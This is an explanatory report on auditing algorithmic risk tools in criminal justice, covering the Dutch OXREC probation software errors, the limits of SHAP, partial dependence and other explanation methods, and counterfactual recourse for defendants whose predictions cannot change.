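The wrong drug coefficient has a much smaller effect. On its own, it would lower Joost's prediction by 1.4 points.

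For prisoners who had served less than six months, the first two defects cancelled out. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners, but because it also used the wrong formula for non-prisoners, it applied the correct one to them. An auditor who tested the program only on short-term prisoners without a drug problem would have found nothing wrong.

ICE curves computed from the faulty software would also have looked normal. Drug abuse still raised the prediction and being a woman still lowered it, because the swap changed S and c but not the direction of any effect. The developers' study could not have revealed the fault either, because it tested the formula on research data and not the program that officers later used. Comparing the program's output with the published formula for even one person on probation, worked out by hand as above, would have revealed the swap. The Inspectorate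 found that the organisations had too few software tests to catch it.

### What the simulation measured

To estimate the effect of these problems, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once using the developers' model with the Dutch calibration and once reproducing the probation software, with its three defects and two missing features.

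| Result | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low | 75% of combinations | 58% |
| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The category was therefore wrong in about 21% of combinations for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. The largest errors exceeded 15 points for general reoffending and reached about 5 points for violent reoffending. Swapping the formulas causes smaller errors for violent reoffending because the prisoner and non-prisoner formulas give closer results. At a total of zero, the two-year violent risk is 22% for prisoners and 18% for non-prisoners, while the general risks are 56% and 44%.

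These percentages are shares of combinations, not people, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. This matters most for the direction of the errors. Three of the four possible entries for time in detention are six months or longer, so most of the combinations probably describe long-term prisoners, whose risk the swap understated. In the Dutch sample of Fazel and colleagues, however, only 13% were prisoners who had served six months or more, while 41% were non-prisoners, whose risk the swap overstated. If the people assessed since 2018 resembled that sample, the swap made the prediction too high for about three times as many people as it made too low. The Inspectorate wrote that correct use would usually have produced a higher risk category, which is true of the combinations but may not be true of the people assessed.

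The benchmark calculation includes migration background, which the probation organisations had deliberately left out because using it would conflict with the constitutional ban on discrimination. Some of the "errors" therefore result from that choice. The government has since attributed the 21% to faults in the software, but the simulation combined those faults with the two missing features, and the Inspectorate did not report their effects separately.

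Rerunning the stored answers from real assessments through a corrected program and counting the changed categories would give a better estimate. Adding each person's migration background could show whether the errors affected one group more than others. The Inspectorate did neither, and it did not examine how the predictions affected probation advice, prosecutors' demands or sentences. It searched published rulings and found 97 that mention an OXREC estimate, but a mention does not show that the estimate changed the outcome.

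### The suspension and the search for a replacement version

The Inspectorate warned the probation organisations in July 2025, and they corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. They suspended OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the government sent the report to parliament with its response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Officers still assess the risk of reoffending, using a structured questionnaire and a check by a colleague. The organisations intend to bring OXREC back after they verify the whole program and investigate whether any of its features discriminate.

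Members of parliament asked why the suspension had taken so long. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary replied on 4 March that the organisations had needed time to agree on new working methods to protect the quality of their advice. She added that neither she nor her officials could establish afterwards whether the defects had changed any advice, because each piece of advice rests on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct.

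Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), another reply of the same date, states that there is no known case of someone demonstrably receiving a harsher punishment because of an algorithm's estimate. This is weak reassurance given the first reply. Nobody can rerun the officers' judgements, but the organisations could identify the people whose category was wrong and whose advice relied on it. The state secretary accepted that ignoring the disputed features of neighbourhood, income or education could make predictions less realistic, and said that the organisations would remove a feature only if it led to an unjustified distinction between groups.

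In the government's Algorithm Register, the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 16 February 2026, lists the tool as "in development" and mentions a new validation on Dutch data. If that validation again omits migration background, it can show whether the predictions are accurate overall but not whether they are equally accurate for people with and without a migration background. The state secretary promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. As of early December, there is no public sign of that report or of a return to OXREC.

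## When an explanation misleads the auditor

The Dutch inspectors could check OXREC's software against a published formula. Auditors who can only query a model, or who have trained a stand-in for it, depend on feature-effect curves and SHAP values. Even when computed correctly, these can mislead because they may describe how the model treats people who don't exist, or measure something other than what the auditor wants to know.

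### Predictions for people who do not exist

ICE curves and partial dependence can rely on the model's predictions for people who hardly ever occur, such as a 19-year-old with 15 convictions. These predictions are untested extrapolations. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

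Suppose a county's data contain three groups of defendants, and two decision trees each predict the chance of a new arrest.

| Defendants | New arrests in the data | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, fewer than 10 convictions | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 25 or older, fewer than 10 convictions | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25 or older, 10 or more convictions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Under 25, 10 or more convictions | No such people | 45% | 60% |

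Tree A splits by age first and gives everyone under 25 the same risk. Tree B splits by convictions first and gives everyone with a long record the same risk. Both trees predict the same risk for each real defendant, because no young person in the county has a long record. But a 19-year-old's ICE curve for convictions is flat in tree A and rises by 15 points in tree B. If half the defendants are under 25, the partial dependence between 0 and 15 convictions rises by 20 points in tree A and 27.5 points in tree B. An auditor of tree A might report that the tool ignores young people's long records, although this finding would apply to no real defendant.

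The curves accurately show what each tree returns, but they misrepresent how the tool treats the people it actually scores.

Hooker and Mentch measured the problem with simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. When they shuffled each feature in turn to measure its importance, random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others that had the same weight. Linear models ranked the features correctly. A tool that adds up points is therefore safer to explain than a more flexible one.

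SHAP values have the same weakness, because their calculation also combines one person's values with other people's. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a regression with interactions to Boston house prices, which averaged about 22.5. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the SHAP value of the tax rate was 448. The calculation included impossible versions of the house, one with a predicted value of −1,000. A random forest and a neural network trained on the same data were much less affected, so the auditor has to check each model.

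The simplest remedy is to show how many real people are near each part of a curve and to end the curve where there are no more. Another is to use accumulated local effects. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that Apley designed them to avoid this problem. In the tree example, this method would use only older defendants to calculate the step to ten convictions.

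When an importance measure shuffles a feature, Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling so that each new value is plausible given the other features. This cut the importance of one housing feature from about 220 to 0.72. But a restricted measure counts only what a feature adds beyond the others. In a version of the ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.9 lowered their true importance by this measure from 0.167 to 0.033, although their weights stayed the same. A neighbourhood entry that largely duplicates other inputs could therefore look unimportant and still raise people's scores.

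### The same model with a different sample

An average effect also depends on whose predictions the auditor averages. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) explains that analysts estimate partial dependence from a particular set of data. In the invented county, two auditors can query the same formula correctly and get different results. One who samples only first-time defendants will find that the address has no effect, while one who samples people with three or more arrests will find an effect of 3 points.

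Hansen and Loftus (2023) examine this problem in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, a workshop paper on fairness audits, by simulating hiring. They generated 2,000 job seekers, of whom 42% applied for a job. The application rate was 23% for one gender and 63% for the other. These rates imply that the gender that applied less often made up about half of the job seekers but less than a third of the applicants.

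In the simulation, experience increases with age, at a different rate for each gender, and more experience improves the chance of an interview. Age itself improves the chance for one gender and reduces it for the other. This difference represents direct discrimination in the records a model would learn from.

Hansen and Loftus then compared two kinds of model:

- **Experience only.** They fitted this model once to the applicants and once to all job seekers, and drew the partial dependence for each. Gender is not an input, so an auditor cannot draw a curve for it. The curve for experience cannot show that gender affected how much experience people had gained.
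- **Experience, age and gender, with the correct interactions.** They fitted this model to the applicants and drew conditional curves, to show why an auditor should examine combinations of characteristics and not one at a time.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the sample alone can change a curve. Suppose that in a model, each year of age raises the chance of an interview by 1 percentage point for one gender and lowers it by 1 point for the other. If an auditor averages the model's predictions over an evenly split population, the curve for age is flat. If the auditor averages the same model's predictions over applicants of whom 70% belong to the first gender, the curve rises by 0.4 points a year.

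Risk tools have a similar selection problem. Everyone in the Broward County file had entered jail, and everyone on Chicago's list had been arrested. If police arrest one group for conduct they overlook in another, a curve computed from such a file will not reveal the difference in treatment.

Hansen and Loftus conclude by questioning whether black-box audits should use any method that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs, but their examples support a narrower conclusion. An auditor can describe the sample, draw separate curves for each group, and repeat the analysis on people who resemble those the court will score. These steps deal with an unrepresentative audit sample, but they can't add the people missing from the training data.

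### Two versions of SHAP, two verdicts on a proxy

To compute SHAP values, the analyst needs the average prediction when only some of a person's features are known. There are two common ways to fill in the unknown ones:

- The **interventional** version draws them from the whole population, whatever the known features are.
- The **conditional** version draws them only from people who match the person on the known features.

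Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another. A proxy is never independent of the characteristic it stands in for, so the choice of version matters in an audit of proxies.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two features that always have the same value. To adapt its example to a risk tool, suppose the score is 1 for people in the North and 0 for everyone else, and the formula does not use race. Half the defendants live in the North, and they are all Black. The other half are all white. A Black defendant then has a score of 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

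| What is known about the defendant | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood | 1 | 1 |
| Race and neighbourhood | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the second row. The interventional version draws a neighbourhood from all defendants, so the average stays at 0.5. The conditional version draws one from Black defendants, who all live in the North. The SHAP value for race is the average of what race adds when it comes first and what it adds after neighbourhood:

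interventional value = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

conditional value = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The interventional version attributes the whole 0.5 difference from the average to neighbourhood and none to race, while the conditional version attributes 0.25 to each.

The interventional value measures direct reliance, and it is correct here because the formula does not use race. The conditional value shows whether race carries information about the score, which is closer to indirect reliance, but it cannot show which feature the formula uses. If the formula used race instead of neighbourhood, both conditional values would still be 0.25.

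Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version is right, since a feature that the model ignores should get no credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional version also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. They point out that an auditor could detect reliance on an excluded sensitive feature in the same way, although a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. For audits, Chen and colleagues have the better argument, as long as the auditor does not present a conditional value as evidence that the formula contains race.

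Another drawback of conditional values is that they can change when a redundant feature is added, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In the example above, suppose the auditor also lists each person's postcode, which here duplicates the neighbourhood. Three features now share the 0.5, and the value for race falls from 0.25 to 0.17, although no score has changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore reach different figures. They find the interventional version no safer, because it relies on people who don't exist, such as a white resident of the North here.

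*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduces a third version, which uses a causal diagram to decide how setting one feature affects the others. In the example, race gets 0.25 if the diagram has an arrow from race to neighbourhood, and 0 if the diagram links them only through a common cause. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that causal values can be split into direct and indirect effects, and that different diagrams lead to different values. An auditor who uses this version therefore has to defend the diagram, as in the path analyses of COMPAS.

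An explanation labelled "SHAP" may use either conditional or interventional averages. Janzing and colleagues point out that the original definition was conditional, but that the software approximated it with interventional averages. Kumar and colleagues add that one program for tree models estimates conditional averages, but cannot assign importance to a feature that the trees do not use. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions. An auditor can also compute both versions, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does in a fairness audit of models trained on US census data.

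### Methods that disagree about the same person

SHAP is one of several feature attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Gradient methods use how steeply the prediction changes with each feature. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for cases similar to one person's.

Two correct explanation methods can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a score equals the number of prior arrests minus 0.1 times age, and the average defendant is 35 with two arrests. A gradient method measures how much the score would change with one more arrest or one more year of age. These slopes are 1 and −0.1, so the method ranks arrests first. SHAP measures how much each input moves a person's score away from the average, which here is the slope times the input's distance from its average. For a 60-year-old with two arrests,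 that is 1 × (2 − 2) = 0 for arrests and −0.1 × (60 − 35) = −2.5 for age, so SHAP ranks age first.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on models trained to reproduce COMPAS's high and low labels. Their data covered 4,937 defendants and seven features, including race, sex, age and number of prior offences. For a neural network, in 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in largely opposite order for several defendants. Disagreement was similar or weaker for logistic regression, a simpler model.

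The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreement between explanations. In a separate study, participants compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions.

| Judgement of the two explanations | Share of responses |
|---|---|
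| Completely agree | 4% |
| Mostly agree | 28% |
| Mostly disagree | 50% |
| Completely disagree | 18% |

These shares do not show how often explanations disagree in general, because the researchers had chosen pairs with varying levels of agreement. More worryingly, in 86% of responses to the conflicts, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An auditor who chose a favourite method could make race seem more or less important through that choice alone.

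One proposed remedy is to test the explanations themselves. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods' explanations of the same prediction of diabetes. The patient's body mass index counted against diabetes in the SHAP explanation and towards it in another. The paper's test measures how well an explanation's top-ranked features can recover the model's predictions for real people. This avoids using impossible people, but it is a poor test of direct reliance. In the county where race and neighbourhood match perfectly, an explanation that wrongly ranked race first would pass, because race predicts every score.

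Disagreement can also come from the choice of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, the earlier race rule and district rule made equally many errors, but a faithful ranking puts race first for the race rule and district first for the district rule. Using the same ranking for both rules would be wrong about one of them, and a ranking that tied the two features would be incomplete. An auditor with access to the tool avoids the problem, because the ranking needs to be faithful only to that model.

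### What attributions can reveal about a model

Choosing the right method does not remove every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values can be no better than guessing for predicting what would happen if a feature changed.

Suppose four models score people using only their neighbourhood's deprivation level, which runs from 1 to 5, and each level is equally common. Because each model uses a single feature, a person's SHAP value is their score minus the average score. The auditor wants to know how deprivation affects the score of someone at level 3.

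| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | SHAP value at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The explanation value for neighbourhood is 0 in models A, B and C. Yet moving this person to a slightly more deprived neighbourhood raises the score in A, lowers it in B and doesn't change it in C. In model D the value is −1, although moving the person one level in either direction doesn't change the score. An auditor who took a value of 0 to mean that neighbourhood does not matter would be wrong about A and B.

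The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP has. First, the values add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. Second, if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own curve. Suppose an auditor uses such values to decide whether a model has some property, such as sensitivity to neighbourhood. The auditor detects the property at some rate when it is present and rules it out at some rate when it is absent. In the worst case, these two rates add up to no more than 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

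The theorem depends on three assumptions. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the person and almost any way elsewhere. The comparison data must include people outside the range that interests the auditor. The feature must take more than a few values. The theorem therefore does not apply to linear formulas, for which SHAP values identify the effects correctly, and it does not apply directly to a yes-or-no entry for race. It does apply to proxies such as age or neighbourhood deprivation in a flexible model.

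Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result does not mean that most SHAP values mislead. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably. None of the data sets came from criminal justice, so the experiments don't give an error rate for risk tools.

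In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They assume that the auditor already knows the type of model and its prediction for one person. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of possible models, where complexity means how well models in the set can fit random labels.

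By this standard, a SHAP explanation is not informative about decision trees in general, but it becomes informative if the auditor knows that the tree has few levels. Gradient explanations become informative if the auditor knows that the prediction has gentle slopes and little curvature. The owner could therefore disclose how simple or stable the model is. The owner could also guarantee that an explanation holds for both the person and everyone similar to them.

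This standard is demanding, because an explanation can rule out some models and still count as uninformative. It also concerns what one person's explanation reveals about the whole model, and an auditor who draws ICE curves for thousands of defendants has much more evidence. The result is a stronger objection to giving a defendant a single list of SHAP values for a complex tool than to auditing the tool with many ICE curves.

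### The consequence for access

An owner who wants to hide a model's reliance on race can make post-hoc explanations of the model show no sign of that reliance. Explanations that the owner supplies are therefore weak evidence, and auditors need to run their own tests on the model in use.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the auditor wants to test whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output cannot change faster than the feature does. By their formula, five random queries detect such sensitivity with 92% probability (1 − 0.6⁵) and never give a false positive. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. To test a race entry, the auditor needs only one extra query per person, with that entry changed and everything else the same. An auditor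 can therefore learn more from querying a tool than from a complete file of its SHAP values.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post-hoc methods can never certify fair reasoning without causal assumptions. This is a serious limit for indirect reliance, since querying the model does not show why race and neighbourhood are related. The claim is too strong for direct reliance, because changing the race entry is an experiment on the model. But the experiment is valid only if the agency uses the model that was tested, which an auditor with access to the agency's software can check.

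### The argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, who led the reanalysis of COMPAS by age, goes further. Günther and colleagues report that in 2019 she called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". She proposes using models that people can read directly instead. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and the auditor may not know what. With a short points formula, the auditor can calculate each score directly and does not need to choose between versions of SHAP.

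In the Catalan prison data, a single points formula was slightly more accurate than the more complex boosted trees. This gives little support to the usual objection that readable models predict less well. When accuracy is this similar, a court gains little from a model it cannot read.

But readable models can still contain proxies, such as the address in the invented county's three-rule formula. Chen and colleagues point out that linear models can depend on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlations with the model's inputs. The simplest model in the hiring simulation is easy to read because experience is its only input, but its predictions still reflect whatever caused one gender to have less experience.

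OXREC's formula is readable, so anyone can calculate what the neighbourhood score adds to a prediction. But the effect on people with a migration background remained unknown, because it could not be worked out from the formula without information about the people assessed, which was missing.

A readable formula is even less help in detecting biased records, because a rule that adds a point for each arrest looks the same whether the arrests reflect more offending or more policing. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for direct reliance on race or sex, where an auditor can read the formula instead of using an explanation.

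## Defendants whose prediction cannot change

Knowing what drives a score does not tell a defendant what would lower it. A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different result. Yacoby, Green and colleagues, in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, write the search for it in one line:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

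Here x is the person's actual data, x′ the changed data, f the model and y′ the desired result. The distance d measures how far apart x and x′ are, for example by counting the entries that differ.

Suppose the invented county treats scores of 3 or less as low. Anna is 22, lives in the North district and has one prior arrest. Her score is 4. Any one of three changes, each to a single entry, would give her a low score.

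| Changed entry | New score | Could Anna make the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25 instead of 22 | 2 | Only by waiting three years |
| No prior arrest | 2 | No, unless the record is wrong |
| South instead of North | 3 | Perhaps, if she can find a home there |

All three are equally close to Anna's real data when measured by the number of changed entries. The search formula doesn't include what Anna can do, so the auditor has to add that separately. Recourse is a person's ability to get a better score by changing something, or to have a wrong score corrected. A prediction is fixed if the person can't make any change that would alter it.

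### Facts that a person cannot act on

Risk tools rely mostly on inputs such as age, sex and past convictions, which defendants have little or no power to change. Everyone ages at the same pace, and nobody can be expected to change sex to get a different score. The number of past convictions can only grow, unless a court overturns or clears one. Every counterfactual for the Public Safety Assessment describes someone with a different age, charge or past.

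Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, part of the state's rules for its sentencing tool, distinguish such static factors from dynamic ones like employment, relationships and substance abuse. Some tools use both. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male PATTERN form*, which rates men in American federal prisons, adds 35 points to the general score for being under 26 and 28 for being 26 to 29. A prisoner therefore loses 7 points on his 26th birthday without doing anything. Serious violence adds 7 points if it happened less than five years ago but only 2 if it happened more than 15 years ago. A prisoner can influence the form's education item by enrolling in a course.

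Features also constrain one another. Someone with no prior convictions can't have a prior conviction for violence, and someone who spends two more years at an address also becomes two years older. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes how a search for counterfactuals can recommend a change that breaks such a rule, or miss a permitted change that would alter the prediction. Unless a search covers every permitted change, finding nothing doesn't prove that the prediction is fixed.

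SHAP values and feature effects are even less reliable as advice, because neither reflects what a person can change or where the high-risk threshold lies. Suppose a tool adds 4 points for being under 25 and 1 for each prior conviction, and subtracts 1 for having a job and 1 for completing a drug programme. It labels anyone with 4 or more points high risk. Emil is 22, has two convictions and no job, and has not completed the programme, so he scores 6. Half of the population is under 25, half has a job, a quarter has completed the programme, and the average number of convictions is one.

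| Emil's entry | SHAP value | Can he change it? | Score if it were different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | +2 | No | 2 |
| Two convictions | +1 | No | 4 with none |
| No job | +0.5 | Yes | 5 |
| No drug programme | +0.25 | Yes | 5 |

The two largest values are for facts Emil cannot change. A feature-effect curve would correctly show that having a job lowers the score by one point, but even with a job and the programme he would score 4 and remain high risk. Neither the values nor the curve would show that he cannot change his prediction.

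### Pennsylvania's sentencing score

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool for judges. The commission approved a formula by seven votes to two in September 2019, over objections that it relied on discriminatory data (Associated Press, *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019). The formula took effect in July 2020.

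The tool adds up points for age, sex, the number and types of prior convictions, the current conviction and any juvenile record. The commission left out race, and also county, which many commentators saw as a proxy for race. The rules divide offenders into three categories:

| Category | Points | Approximate share of offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Under 5 | 18% |
| Typical risk | 5 to under 12 | 78% |
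| High risk | 12 or more | 4% |

Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, asked whether age and sex alone could prevent someone from being rated low risk. They held both fixed and let everything in the criminal record vary, as long as the entries were consistent with one another. They found two groups whose members cannot score under 5 with any record, and gave men aged 21 to 25 as an example.

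*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding more strongly, saying that the score predicts every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, regardless of his criminal history. This goes further than the official categories, which class a man who scores 5 as "typical risk", like most people the tool rates. Lawless and colleagues' audit establishes that these men can't get a low-risk label even with the cleanest possible record.

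Age and sex can together rule out a low-risk prediction, even for a person with the best possible record. Suppose a tool rates scores below 5 as low risk. Being 21 to 25 adds 4 points, being 30 to 39 adds 2, being male adds 1, and a person with the best possible record gets no other points. With that record, a 23-year-old woman scores 4 and a 35-year-old man scores 3, so both are low risk. A 23-year-old man scores 5 and is not low risk, though neither his age nor his sex would rule that out alone. The formula has no interaction between age and sex, because being male adds 1 point at every age. The two features have a joint effect only because their points add up to the threshold.

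The finding is therefore about protected characteristics as well as recourse. The tool relies directly on sex, and for some young adults sex alone determines whether they can be labelled low-risk. An audit that reported only the average effect of sex, which is one point in this example, would miss this.

However, the commission found that without sex as a factor, the tool predicted women's reoffending less accurately, wrongly placing fewer women in the low category and more in the high one. Accuracy for men did not change, because men made up 80% of the sample. A narrower remedy would be to cap the combined points for age and sex at 4, so that anyone with a clean enough record could score below 5. The commission would need to test how this affected accuracy.

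### Why earlier reviews could miss it

Cheon and colleagues write that the failure went undetected even though the score was simple, its designers intended many kinds of experts to scrutinise it, and third parties had audited it periodically. The July 2019 draft was the commission's fifth, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019). The research listed in the commission's *Risk Assessment* includes a 2019 external review by Carnegie Mellon University and the commission's own 2015 study of removing age, gender and county.

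The commission had therefore examined the features responsible, and it may have known that some young men could not score low. But studies of accuracy and average error are poorly suited to finding this problem, because a tool can predict well for young men as a group and still give none of them a low-risk label.

Checking the people in a data set is not enough either, because the data may contain nobody with the cleanest possible record. Lawless and colleagues instead prove that a result is fixed for a whole group. For men of 23 in the invented version, the conditions for a low score are:

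- points for age and sex = 5;
- points for everything else ≥ 0;
- total points ≤ 4.

Adding the first two lines gives a total of at least 5, which contradicts the third. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever such a set of conditions has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction of this kind. The weights are a proof that covers every possible member of the group. A group is defined by a range of values for each feature, and the researchers' program searches for the largest group for which it can find such a proof.

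An outsider can do this without confidential records, because it requires only the formula and a description of the possible defendants. In a test on credit data, Lawless and colleagues compared this method with checking only the people in the training data. The simpler check wrongly cleared 37.4% of 155 groups that each contained at least one possible applicant with a fixed prediction. But the proof works only for linear models, which excludes most of the flexible models that auditors find hardest to read.

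### Testing other models by sampling

Cheon and colleagues' method, responsiveness verification, works on any model the auditor can query. For each person, it estimates responsiveness, the share of permitted changes that lead to the desired result.

1. The auditor defines the permitted changes. These rules state which features can move, in which direction, and what else must change with them.
2. A program draws random versions of the person that obey the rules. It samples linked features together and discards impossible combinations.
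3. The auditor runs the model on these n versions and calculates

   estimated responsiveness = number of versions with the desired result / n

4. The auditor calculates how large the true share could be, given the sample.

The last step matters most when none of the sampled versions succeeds. If the true share were at least τ, the chance of n failures in a row would be at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. To keep the risk of wrongly calling a prediction unresponsive below α, the auditor needs

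n > ln α / ln(1 − τ)

With α at 5%, the auditor needs 29 versions if τ is 10% and 299 if τ is 1%. One success proves that the prediction can change, even if successes are too rare to reach the threshold.

The researchers tested the method on German credit data, where they could calculate the true answer by listing every permitted change. With 30 sampled versions per person, the estimates were off by 4.4% on average. The test detected 88% of the unresponsive predictions, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

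An auditor may be unsure about the rules in the first step, for example whether a person can change address before a hearing. Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under each plausible set of rules. The auditor has to determine which rules are right only if the prediction is unresponsive under some sets but not others.

### The 5,084 fixed predictions in New York

To try the method on reoffending, Cheon and colleagues used data on 29,400 people from New York State, taken from a federal study of prisoners released in 1994. They trained models to predict rearrest within three years from 14 features. They allowed the counts of prior arrests and offences to fall towards zero, and participation in treatment, education or vocational programmes to increase. Age at release, sex, time served and labels for drug and alcohol abuse had to stay the same.

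Defendants cannot choose to erase their arrests. As in the Pennsylvania audit, the rules clear the record only hypothetically, to test whether the model would still predict rearrest. If the auditor had treated criminal history as unchangeable, at least as many defendants would have had predictions that could not change.

The researchers called a prediction fixed if the test showed that fewer than 1% of the permitted versions changed it. They found 5,084 people with fixed predictions. The paper reports this as 17.3% of the people predicted to be rearrested, but 5,084 is 17.3% of all 29,400 people, so the share among those predicted to be rearrested must be higher. A simple logistic regression also produced fixed predictions. It was wrong about 31% of people in the test data, so some of the fixed predictions are probably wrong.

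To find the cause, Cheon and colleagues lifted one constraint at a time, sampled again and measured how much responsiveness rose. The average increase was largest when they let age at release or the drug-abuse label vary, and these changes largely eliminated the fixed predictions. They concluded that the model relied on these features rather than on criminal history.

The two gains mean different things for the people concerned. Lifting the constraint on age compares a young prisoner with hypothetical versions of himself at other ages. This shows how much the model relies on age, but it gives him nothing he can act on. A person may, however, overcome a drug problem. If the agency would update that label after successful treatment, treating it as fixed overstates the number of people without recourse.

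The researchers also expect that removing age and the drug label would largely solve the problem. That does not follow from the test, because a model refitted without them could put more weight on other fixed features, such as time served.

The 1% threshold can also count a prediction as fixed when clearing the defendant's record would change it. Suppose a man has nine prior arrests, four felonies and five misdemeanours, and zero on all other counts. The rules require felonies and misdemeanours to be zero only when arrests are zero, so there are 9 × 5 × 6 + 1 = 271 permitted records. If the model would change its prediction only for the completely clean record, his responsiveness would be 1/271, or 0.4%, which is below the threshold. To check whether a clean record would help, an auditor can set all the counts to zero and query the model once for each combination of programmes.

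### How judges read counterfactuals

Counterfactuals might also help the judge who receives the score. A judge who learned that one old conviction had changed the score might ask what that conviction was for. Yacoby and colleagues tested this idea with eight sitting judges, four from a state in the Mountain region and four from one in the Southwest. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, and they had served an average of 16.4 years.

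The researchers adapted realistic cases from 500 anonymised records from a county in Iowa and invented the defendants' names and other personal details. Each judge saw a defendant's risk factors and a recommendation on a scale from A, the least restrictive, to F. The judges thought aloud while reaching a decision. They then saw which changes to a single risk factor would have altered the recommendation, and could revise their decision. They completed 4.4 cases on average in interviews of about an hour.

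For the 21-year-old described at the start of this report, who has a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction, such an explanation might be that without the pending charge, the score for a new arrest would be 3 instead of 4.

The counterfactuals did not change the judges' decisions. At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant, even though they had completed a tutorial and comprehension questions. Once they understood, they disregarded the changes, saying they had to decide about the actual person before them. Further coaching on how to use the information made no difference.

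Yacoby and colleagues suspect the reason is legal training. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, for example whether a victim would still have been injured, but they do not ask what would have happened if the defendant had had a different history.

The judges' reaction is partly reasonable, because a defendant's sentence or bail should not depend on a charge that might never have existed. But they also overlooked what the counterfactuals showed about the tool, such as how close a defendant was to a milder recommendation. A judge who knows that one minor entry made the difference has a reason to check that entry and give the recommendation less weight.

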